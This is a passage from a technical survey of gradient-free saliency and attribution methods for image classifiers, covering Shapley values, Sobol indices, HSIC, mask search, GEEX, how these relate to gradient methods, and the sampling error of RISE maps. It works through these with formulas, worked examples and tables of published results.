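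$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. In the four-region example, A comes before B in half of the orders. A then adds 0.6 and B adds 0.2. In the other half, B adds nothing and A adds 0.8. The averages are 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B.

These are also the Banzhaf values, because no more than two regions interact. The two measures differ once three regions interact. In the earlier example, where the score rises from 0 to 1 only when three regions are all visible, each region has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 but a Shapley value of 1/3, because it comes last in a third of the orders. Shapley values are the only scores that always satisfy completeness, treat interchangeable regions equally, give zero to a region that never matters, and add together when two target scores are added.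 Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary for this reason.

Computing it directly would take $2^d$ model runs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values from LIME's regression. It drops the penalty and uses the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The denominator is zero for the empty picture and the whole picture, so both have infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that this forces the linear model to match those two scores exactly, which gives completeness. The software described in *shapr* (2025) can replace the infinite weights with a large number such as one million. It always includes the empty and whole pictures and draws the other subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

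These weights strongly favour pictures that are almost empty or almost complete. With 49 regions, about 23% of the draws either show only one region or hide only one. RISE with a keep probability of 0.5 would almost never draw such a mask.

Covert and colleagues show that the same regression with different weights gives other known methods. The table lists these methods with their scores for the four-region picture.

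| Masked pictures that count | Resulting summary | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, and those with one region hidden | Occlusion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Empty picture, and those with one region visible | Effect of each region by itself | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| All, equally | Banzhaf value | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

B scores 0.2, 0 or 0.1 for the same model and picture. B adds 0.2 when A is visible and nothing when A is hidden, so none of these values is wrong. The example is mild because A ranks first in all three cases. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with the exponential weights that LIME normally uses and found that the choice of weights significantly changes how the regression attributes non-linear effects.

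### Sobol indices

Engineers and physicists have long used Sobol indices to find which inputs of a simulation cause most of the variation in its result. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied them to masked pictures. Random masks make the target score vary, and a region's index is the share of this variance that the region causes.

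Let $M_i$ be the mask value of region $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ the values of all the others, drawn independently. The first-order index measures what the region does by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total index adds every interaction in which the region takes part. It equals the variance that remains, on average, when one fixes all the other regions:

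$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and a large gap means that the region's effect depends on other regions. In the goldfish example with a keep probability of 0.5, each fish has a first-order index of 0.03, because the other fish usually keep the score at 1, but a total index of 0.52. The total index therefore reveals the fish that Occlusion misses, though it doesn't show which regions interact.

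For the four-region picture with binary masks, the score's variance is 0.1275. Region A alone accounts for 0.1225 of it, region B alone for 0.0025, and their interaction for another 0.0025, so the total indices are 0.125 / 0.1275 = 0.98 for A and 0.005 / 0.1275 = 0.04 for B.

Both methods rank A above B and assign no importance to C and D, but Occlusion makes A four times as important as B, while the total Sobol index makes it 25 times as important. The ratios differ mainly because variance is measured in squared units. Taking square roots reduces the Sobol ratio to 5, close to Occlusion's 4. On a heatmap, B would be clearly visible with Occlusion but almost as dark as the background with Sobol. A test that uses only the order of the regions would give both methods the same result.

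To estimate the indices, Fel and colleagues compare pairs of masks that differ in a single region. (The bold letters below stand for matrices and have nothing to do with regions A to D.)

1. Draw two matrices of masks, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns each. Every row is one mask, and every column belongs to one region.
2. For each region $i$, make a matrix $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$ by copying $\mathbf{A}$ and replacing column $i$ with column $i$ of $\mathbf{B}$.
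3. Run the model on every row of every matrix, which takes $N(d+2)$ runs.
4. With $\hat V$ as the variance of the scores from $\mathbf{A}$, compute

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big(f(\mathbf{A}_j) - f(\mathbf{C}^{(i)}_j)\Big)^2$$

Row $j$ of $\mathbf{A}$ and row $j$ of $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$ can differ only in region $i$, so any difference between their scores is due to that region. The variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws, hence the factor of 2. For instance, if a row of $\mathbf{A}$ shows regions A, C and D and the exchange hides A, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and the row adds $(0.7 - 0.1)^2 = 0.36$ to the sum for region A. The first-order index instead uses the rows of $\mathbf{B}$, which share only region $i$ with $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$.

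Fel and colleagues used a grid of 11 × 11 cells and 32 rows, which gives 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. They chose the masks with a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random draws. Their mask values can take any value from 0 to 1, so a region can be half faded. If the four-region formula also held for partly faded regions, B's total index would drop from 0.04 to 0.03, because partial fading produces less interaction.

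Variance has no direction. If region A lowered the score by as much as it now raises it, its index would be the same, and the map would present evidence against the class as important without saying so. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant that takes its sign from Occlusion:

$$\hat S^{\Delta}_{T_i} = \hat S_{T_i} \times \mathrm{sign}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the picture with only region $i$ hidden. The signed map placed its highest point on the right object more often in three of four combinations of network and photo collection. Photographs in these collections often show several kinds of object, and hiding an object of another kind also changes the score. On ImageNet, where Fel and colleagues assume one object per picture, the signed variant was worse at identifying the pixels whose removal lowers the score. They recommend it only for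 pictures with several labels. A likely weakness is that the sign depends on a single comparison. With redundant parts such as the goldfish, the difference is zero or close to it, so the sign is either zero, which erases the region from the map, or determined by tiny fluctuations.

The share of the input that the masks hide also affects the results. When Fel and colleagues explained film-review classifiers, their Sobol masks removed half of the words on average. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, found the decisive words more reliably. When the Sobol masks removed far fewer words, the two methods performed about equally on the language model BERT.

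### HSIC

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces variance with a general measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). If hiding or showing a region does not affect the output, the region's mask value and the output are independent. A region's score increases with the strength of the dependence.

HSIC works with pairs of model runs. One function, the kernel $k$, measures how similar the mask values of a region are in two runs, and another, $l$, measures how similar the outputs are. If runs with similar mask values also tend to have similar outputs, the two are dependent. With $N$ runs, $k$ fills an $N \times N$ table $K$, and $l$ fills a table $L$. The estimate is

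$$\mathrm{HSIC} \approx \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\, \mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $H$ has $1 - 1/N$ on the diagonal and $-1/N$ elsewhere, so multiplying by it subtracts the row and column averages. The trace $\mathrm{tr}$ then adds up the products of corresponding entries. All regions share the same $N$ runs, whereas the Sobol method needs an extra matrix of masks for each region.

Novello and colleagues use binary masks with a keep probability of 0.5 and set $k$ to ½ if the region has the same state in both runs and to −½ if it does not. For the outputs they use a bell-shaped function of the difference, which is 1 for equal outputs and falls towards 0. With these choices the definition reduces to a simple comparison:

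$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\,l \mid \text{same state}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,l \mid \text{different state}\,]\Big)$$

For the four-region picture, the width of the bell is set to 0.4, the median of the outputs. The average similarity of the outputs of two runs is 0.97 if A has the same state in both and 0.23 if it doesn't. A's score is a quarter of the difference, or 0.185. For B the similarities are 0.615 and 0.586, and the score is 0.007. A's score is again about 25 times B's, although a different width would change the ratio. Like variance, HSIC doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the output.

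Since HSIC compares whole distributions, it can detect a region that makes the output more variable without changing its mean, which the first-order Sobol index would miss. But HSIC can still miss a region that matters only together with another. Novello and colleagues give an example with three variables in which the output is 1 if the first is low and exactly one of the other two is high. The second and third variables each have an HSIC of zero, although both are essential. In the equivalent case with binary masks, each would have a total Sobol index of 2/3.

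To find such cases, one can compute the HSIC of two regions jointly and subtract their individual scores:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{i \times j} = \mathrm{HSIC}_{(i,j)} - \mathrm{HSIC}_i - \mathrm{HSIC}_j$$

With an ordinary kernel, subtracting the individual scores does not fully remove their effect from the joint score. In the three-variable example, the joint score of the first and second variables was nearly five times that of the second and third, merely because the first is important by itself. Novello and colleagues instead use the kernel $(1 + k_i)(1 + k_j)$ for the pair, where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the ±½ kernels of the two regions. This expands to $1 + k_i + k_j + k_i k_j$. The constant has no effect on HSIC, and the two single terms give exactly the individual scores, so the subtraction leaves only the interaction $k_i k_j$. This simple form of $k$ requires a keep probability of 0.5. In the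 four-region picture, the interaction between A and B is 0.004, half of B's own score.

The calculation needs no further model runs. In one photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say that not every picture shows notable interactions. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of regions, and the highest of so many estimates will tend to be too high by chance. Repeating the calculation with new masks would help test whether a surprising pair is a chance result.

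### Searching for the best mask

All the methods so far score each region. Search-based methods instead look for the set of regions that best supports the prediction. Older methods with a similar aim, such as Meaningful Perturbations, use gradients to adjust a mask, but a search can also work with forward passes alone.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, a greedy search that a method called LIMA introduced in 2024. The search starts from an empty picture, tries adding each region, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats this with the remaining regions. The explanation is the order in which the regions were added. With 64 regions, the search takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model, and the number grows with the square of the number of regions. With PhaseWin, from 2026,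 the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, but the method falls short of the greedy search on some pictures.

The greedy search can go wrong at the first step. Suppose region 1 scores 0.5 alone, regions 2 and 3 score 0.3 each alone but 0.9 together, and region 1 scores 0.6 with either of the others. The search takes region 1 first, so its best pair scores 0.6 and it never tries the pair that scores 0.9. Dividing the picture into smaller regions makes this more likely, because it splits an object into fragments that mean little by themselves.

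Gu and colleagues propose two ways of finding a better starting point for the greedy search. One of them, CoPAIR, joins the fine regions into larger groups, tests each group, and then tests all pairs among the best ones. It normally starts from the best pair, but uses a single group if that group scores high enough and the pair adds little. If the score is still too low, it adds one more group. It then ranks the fine regions inside the chosen groups, keeps just enough of the top ones to reach 80% of the groups' score, and returns the rest to the pool for the greedy search. The large groups make the starting point more stable, but they can include background, so their outline covers too much to serve as an explanation by itself.

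TRACE searches directly for the best set of exactly $k$ fine regions. It keeps a preference value for each region, all equal at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of masks with $k$ visible regions each, so that regions with higher preference values appear more often.
2. Run the model on all of them and select the masks with the highest scores.
3. Move each region's preference value towards its frequency among the selected masks.

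TRACE returns the best mask it has tried, which may not be the best possible one. The number of runs is the number of rounds times the batch size, no matter how finely one divides the picture. The mask can be the final explanation or the starting point for a greedy search. Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to models that answer questions about pictures. On RePOPE, a test for answers that mention objects not in the picture, a single mask corrected 94% of the wrong answers they examined from one model and 96% from another.

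A search for the highest score has a risk that averaging over random masks largely avoids. Among a huge number of possible masks, some may score high because of an accidental combination of fragments that plays no part in the model's response to the whole picture. A stricter objective can reduce this risk:

$$F(S) = \alpha\, f(x_S) + (1 - \alpha)\,\big(1 - f(x_{D \setminus S})\big)$$

The first term is high if the selected regions are enough for the prediction, and the second is high if the prediction fails without them. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The second term needs an extra model run for each mask, and Gu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

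## Do masking methods and gradient methods measure the same thing?

RISE multiplies each random mask by the model's score for the masked picture and averages the results. If we replace the masks with random noise added to the picture, the same procedure estimates a gradient without access to the model's internals. Masking and gradient methods therefore overlap, but some of them give different answers for the same model and input, however much computation they use.

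### A gradient from outputs alone

Add independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, and let $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$ be the average score of the noisy copies. This average is itself a model, a smoothed version of $f$. With $z = x + \varepsilon$ for the noisy input and $\varphi_\sigma$ for the density of the noise, it becomes

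$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\, \varphi_\sigma(z - x)\, dz$$

Now $x$ appears only in the density, which has a known formula, so one can differentiate without knowing anything about the inside of $f$. The density is proportional to $e^{-\|z - x\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is the density itself times $(z - x)/\sigma^2$. Since $z - x$ is the noise, this gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\, \frac{z - x}{\sigma^2}\, \varphi_\sigma(z - x)\, dz = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varepsilon]}{\sigma^2}$$

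The right-hand side is a score-weighted average of the noise patterns. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the average of $(3 + \varepsilon)^2 \varepsilon$ is $6\sigma^2$, because odd powers of the noise average to zero. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives 6, the correct derivative. The noise has mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[f\varepsilon]$ is also the covariance between the score and the noise. RISE estimates the corresponding covariance between the score and the mask, once the mean score is subtracted.

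SmoothGrad estimates the same gradient with backward passes. It moves the derivative inside the average, $\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)]$, and computes $\nabla f$ for each noisy copy. Moving the derivative inside requires that $f$ has no jumps. The decision tree that splits at an income of 30,000 does have one. If its output rises from 0 to 1 at the split, the applicant earns 31,000 and the noise is 1,000, averaging derivatives gives zero, while the score-weighted average gives the true slope of the smoothed model, 0.24 per 1,000 of income.

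### GEEX

An estimated gradient suffers from saturation just as an exact one does. Cai and Wunder therefore proposed GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), which averages such estimates along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input, as Integrated Gradients does with exact gradients. With $n$ queries and Gaussian noise, the map is

$$M = \frac{x - x'}{n} \odot \sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_j (x - x') + \varepsilon_j\big)\, \frac{\varepsilon_j}{\sigma^2}$$

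Each query has its own random position $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1 and its own noise pattern $\varepsilon_j$. An earlier version in the same paper uses a fixed set of positions, with many noise patterns at each. Giving each query its own position covers the line more densely, and neighbouring queries can still be combined because the gradient is similar at their positions. The noise patterns do not depend on the picture, so the same set can be used for every picture. Cai and Wunder also pair each pattern with its negative, which cancels the part of the score that is the same for both.

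They prove five properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if $x$ and $x'$ differ in one input value and the model's outputs differ, that value gets a nonzero score.
- Insensitivity: an input value that the model ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models with identical outputs get the same map.
- Linearity: the map of a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps.

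Cai and Wunder state these guarantees in terms of probability, for a sufficiently large number of queries. With a finite number, a pixel that the model ignores will usually get a small score by chance.

The proof of completeness also has a gap. It relies on the estimate converging to the gradient of $f$, but by the identity above, the estimate converges to the gradient of $f_\sigma$. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, the gradient is 0, but the estimate converges to $3\sigma^2$. The scores therefore add up to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$, the difference between the smoothed model's outputs, and the other guarantees that rest on completeness also apply to the smoothed model. This matters most when the noise is wide. Cai and Wunder set $\sigma$ to 1.0 for greyscale pictures and 0.3 for photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1.0 is as large as the whole range from black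 to white.

GEEX was tested on a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and on Inception V3, a larger network, for ImageNet. Every gradient-free method had 5,000 queries per picture. The test removes pixels from highest to lowest saliency score and averages the share of the model's original target score lost, so higher values are better. Each removed pixel is replaced with either its value in the reference input or a random Gaussian value.

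| Pictures and replacement | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | RISE | LIME | Raw gradient estimate | GEEX | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reference | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.309 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.845 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.852 | 0.949 | 0.370 |
| Fashion-MNIST, reference | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.935 | 0.357 |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.936 | 0.429 |
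| ImageNet, reference | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 0.795 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, noise | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.729 | 0.906 | 0.743 |

On the small pictures, the raw gradient estimate scores within 0.007 of SmoothGrad. The identity predicts this agreement, although equal scores don't prove that the maps are equal. GEEX beats the other gradient-free methods in every row, and on the small pictures it also beats Integrated Gradients, by at most 0.014. Cai and Wunder attribute this lead to GEEX's denser coverage of the line. The table doesn't include Integrated Gradients with more steps, which would test that explanation.

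On ImageNet, GEEX scores below Integrated Gradients, but the gap narrows as the number of queries grows. Part of GEEX's score there may come from the picture rather than the model. The reference $x'$ for ImageNet is a blurred copy of the picture $x$, so $x - x'$ is large mainly along edges, and multiplying by it adds those edges to the map whatever the model computes. Ancona and colleagues had already noted that it is unclear how much of the sharpness of such maps comes from the picture itself. A map of random numbers multiplied by $x - x'$ would be a better control than a random order of pixels.

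### Why the number of dimensions matters

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a gradient has one derivative for each. RISE with a 7 × 7 grid estimates 49 values. A linear model shows what this difference costs. Let $f(x) = \sum_k g_k x_k$, and subtract the score of the original picture from the score of each noisy copy. A single query then estimates the derivative $g_i$ as

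$$\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2} \sum_k g_k \varepsilon_k = g_i\, \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{\sigma^2} + \sum_{k \neq i} g_k\, \frac{\varepsilon_k \varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term averages to $g_i$. The second averages to zero, but it contains a random contribution from every other input value, because the noise changes all of them at once and the model returns a single number. If all $d$ derivatives are equally large, the typical error after $n$ queries, relative to the derivative itself, is

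$$\sqrt{\frac{d + 1}{n}}$$

With 5,000 queries, the error is 10% of the quantity being estimated for 49 values, 40% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and about 550% for 150,528 values. Reducing the last error to 10% would take 15 million queries, whereas one backward pass gives all the derivatives of this model exactly. Binary masks on 49 cells have almost the same error as noise on 49 values, so the advantage of RISE comes from using few cells, not from masking instead of adding noise.

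Real networks are less extreme, because a few input values usually have much larger derivatives than the rest and stand out sooner. Users also don't normally need an accurate value for the blue component of one pixel. RISE does not provide that detail, because each cell of its 7 × 7 grid changes about 3,072 input values together.

GEEX makes a smaller compromise on ImageNet by blurring its noise patterns with a filter five pixels wide, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Cai and Wunder concede that this violates the assumption of independent noise and describe it as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness.

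### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs, which looks quite different from averaging gradients. Yet Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that one version of it has the same expected result as SmoothGrad. In a least-squares fit with independent inputs, the coefficient of each input is its covariance with the score divided by its variance. If the inputs are noisy copies of $x$, the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[f \varepsilon_i]$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient is the Gaussian-noise identity again. In general, for noise with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both methods converge to

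$$\Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(a, f(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$$

Blurring the noise in GEEX makes it correlated, so by this formula the score-weighted average is $\Sigma \nabla f_\sigma$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would recover the gradient, but Cai and Wunder appear to divide by $\sigma^2$ as though the noise were independent, which gives a blurred gradient.

The proof applies to what Agarwal and colleagues call C-LIME. It assumes continuous inputs, the same Gaussian noise for both methods, a linear surrogate, equal weights for all samples and no penalty on the coefficients. Ordinary LIME for images switches whole superpixels on and off and weights the samples by their closeness to the original image, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem is also stated for any function $f$, but the proof uses Stein's lemma, which fails for functions with jumps. For the decision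 tree above, C-LIME would give 0.24 per 1,000 of income and SmoothGrad would give zero.

Two methods that agree in expectation may still need different numbers of samples. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. This number grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d \ln d$ for C-LIME, which fits the calculation for the linear model. The bounds are far from tight. In tests on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping, the two methods gave nearly the same result after about 100 samples. However, these models had only 2 to 15 inputs, so the tests provide little evidence about images.

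### Image LIME and Integrated Gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed LIME with superpixels and found a link to Integrated Gradients instead. They first computed the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of masked pictures grows. For a linear model with weights $\lambda_u$, the coefficient of superpixel $J$ is

$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u (x_u - x'_u)$$

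where $x'$ is the replacement picture, by default the mean colour of each superpixel. This is exactly what Integrated Gradients gives when one adds up its scores over the superpixel. The result doesn't depend on how strongly LIME favours nearly complete pictures. It does ignore LIME's small penalty on the coefficients, which hardly matters with the default of 1,000 masked pictures and about 100 superpixels.

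For a nonlinear model, the link is only approximate. It requires the model to behave almost linearly on the masked pictures, with slopes equal to the average gradient on the line between the original and the replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing the five most positive superpixels from each method on 1,000 pictures per model. They divided the number of superpixels the two lists shared by the number that appeared in at least one list, so two lists of five that share three superpixels score 3/7, or 0.43. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.99 and networks with 4 to 12 layers scored 0.81 to 0.71. On ImageNet photographs, MobileNetV2 scored 0.43, DenseNet121 0.42 and Inception V3 0.35. Superpixels chosen at random would score about 0.05.

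The methods thus often select some of the same superpixels, but they are far from interchangeable on large networks, and their coefficients differ considerably even when they select the same superpixels. The link disappears for models whose output changes in jumps. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients returns a blank map, while LIME can still detect the effect of hiding a superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When hidden superpixels are replaced with black, LIME gives a superpixel that contains the whole shape a coefficient of 1. If even a tiny part of the shape lies in a second superpixel, both superpixels get about 0.5 when all masked pictures are weighted equally.

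### Local sensitivity and the effect of removal

Ancona and colleagues distinguish two tasks for an attribution method. Local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and global attribution describes what a feature contributes compared with its absence. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\, x_1 + 10\, x_2$$

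The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 to the final capital and the second \$10,000. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. In a linear model, multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives that investment's contribution, but no such conversion exists in general for nonlinear models.

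Saturation makes the difference larger. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

at the point (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value. Either input is enough by itself to raise the output to its maximum. The gradient is zero, because the sum is 2 and small changes leave it above 1. Occlusion also gives zero to both inputs, as it did to the five goldfish. Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the first half of this line the sum is below 1 and both derivatives are 1, and on the second half both are 0, so each input gets 0.5. With random masks and a keep probability of 0.5, revealing $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is hidden and by nothing if it is visible. The average effect is again 0.5.

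Ancona and colleagues show that Occlusion is also an average of derivatives, taken as a single input moves from zero to its actual value. The same reasoning extends to random masks. For a function without jumps, all these methods average the same derivative over different points. The table lists the points for $x_1$.

| Method | Where it averages the derivative | Score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | At (1, 1) only | 0 |
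| SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ | At random points around (1, 1) | 0.24 |
| Occlusion | On the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Random masks, $p = 0.5$ | On the lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 1) to (1, 1), equally | 0.5 |

Gradient-based and gradient-free methods each include one method that gives 0 and one that gives 0.5, so whether a method uses gradients does not explain the difference. The agreement at 0.5 is something of a coincidence. With a keep probability of 0.9, the average effect under random masks falls to 0.1. For the three-input function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/3, while random masks at $p = 0.5$ give 1/4.

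None of these scores can predict the effect of every removal, because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features. Occlusion's zeros correctly predict that removing one input has no effect, but they also predict no effect from removing both, which causes a loss of 1. The scores of 0.5 correctly predict that loss, but they also predict a loss of 0.5 from removing one input, when there is none. Ancona and colleagues proved that Occlusion and the gradient-based methods they studied can predict the effect of removing any number of features only if the model behaves linearly.

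They saw the same pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Setting pixels to zero in the order given by Occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They conclude that Occlusion is better at finding the few pixels that matter most individually, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing the joint effect of many. All their methods gave practically the same result on a shallow, nearly linear network for film reviews.

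Two maps may therefore differ because they measure different things, without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is meaningful only relative to its reference, path or distribution of masks. Gradient-free methods can disagree just as much with each other. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, found an average rank correlation of only 0.30 between LIME and SHAP on a classifier that detects malicious circuits in chips.

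But some differences between maps do come from errors, and the mathematics helps to identify them. For a network without jumps, SmoothGrad and the score-weighted average of the same Gaussian noise estimate the same quantity, so any difference between their maps should shrink as the number of samples grows. If it doesn't, the code or the settings are wrong. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, however, the difference between the 0 from Occlusion and the 0.5 from Integrated Gradients will remain however many samples are used.

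## How many model evaluations does a stable map need?

A RISE map comes from a finite number of random masks, so a second run with new masks gives a slightly different map. The sampling error is the difference between such a map and the one that infinitely many masks would give. It depends on the number of masks, the keep probability and how much the target score varies from mask to mask. Part of this error is avoidable without running the model again.

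### The sampling error of a RISE map

Take one region and binary masks. Mask $i$ contributes $M_i f_i / p$ to the region's average, where $M_i$ is 1 if the mask shows the region and $f_i$ is the target score. With $N$ independent masks, the variance of the average is the variance of one contribution divided by $N$. Because $M^2 = M$ for a value that is 0 or 1, the variance of one contribution is

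$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{Mf}{p}\right) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M f^2] - (\mathbb{E}[Mf])^2}{p^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2 \mid M = 1]}{p} - S^2$$

where $S$ is the region's true importance. Let $\sigma_1^2$ be the variance of the score among the masks that show the region. Then $\mathbb{E}[f^2 \mid M = 1] = \sigma_1^2 + S^2$, and the standard error of the region's importance is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + (1 - p)\,S^2}{pN}}$$

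The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of masks. Going from 4,000 masks to 8,000 reduces it by only 29%, and halving it takes four times as many masks.

The term $\sigma_1^2$ is there because the other regions also change the score. The term $(1-p)S^2$ has a different cause, which is easiest to see with a model that ignores its input and always returns the score $c$. Every region should then get exactly $c$. But $\sigma_1^2$ is zero and $S$ equals $c$, so the formula gives

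$$\mathrm{SE} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{pN}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.45$ and $N = 4{,}000$, this is about 0.007. The error arises because random masks show some regions more often than others, which is also one cause of the background patches in RISE maps. Among 40 irrelevant regions, the luckiest will typically lie about two standard errors above the true value, or 0.015. (With the smooth masks that RISE really uses, the error is about a third smaller, because interpolated mask values vary less than zeros and ones.)

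Dividing by each pixel's actual coverage instead of the expected coverage removes this part:

$$\hat S(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\, f_i}{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)}$$

A constant score now gives exactly $c$ everywhere, and for large $N$ the standard error shrinks to $\sigma_1/\sqrt{pN}$. The only extra work is adding up the masks. Subtracting the mean score from every $f_i$ before weighting the masks has nearly the same effect, but subtracting it from the finished map does not, because that leaves the differences between pixels unchanged.

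Dividing by actual coverage helps most when the score is high for almost every mask, as with the five goldfish. At $p = 0.5$, each fish has an importance of 1 and the background 0.97, a gap of 0.03. With 4,000 masks and the ordinary formula, the standard error of that gap is 0.022, so some background regions will outrank some fish. Dividing by actual coverage gives every fish exactly 1, because the score is 1 whenever a fish is visible, and reduces the standard error of the gap to 0.004.

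### Published budgets

Petsiuk and colleagues say they chose the number of masks for each network empirically. They repeated their experiments three times with new masks. The share of pictures in which the highest point of the map fell on the right object had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points between runs. This suggests that the average over a test set is stable, but it is much weaker evidence that a single map is, because random errors largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of pictures.

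*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses the same budget of 4,000 masks to run RISE on classifiers that recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. Its formula does not divide by the keep probability, which does not change the ranking of the pixels or remove the coverage error.

| Method | Year | Regions | Model evaluations per picture | Used by |
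|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, VGG16 | 2018 | 7 × 7 | 4,000 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 2018 | 7 × 7 | 8,000 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| LIME | 2018 | superpixels | 1,000 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Sobol | 2021 | 11 × 11 | 3,936 | Fel and colleagues |
| HSIC, efficient version | 2022 | 7 × 7 | 764 | Novello and colleagues |
| HSIC, accurate version | 2022 | 7 × 7 | 1,536 | Novello and colleagues |
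| RISE, wafer classifiers | 2026 | 8 × 8 | 4,000 | Jia and colleagues |

The figure of 764 is as printed, but it may be a misprint, since half of 1,536 is 768. The LIME figure is its software's default, not a test result. None of these numbers is a minimum, and they come from grids of different fineness, so the table does not rank the methods by efficiency.

### Does the number of regions matter?

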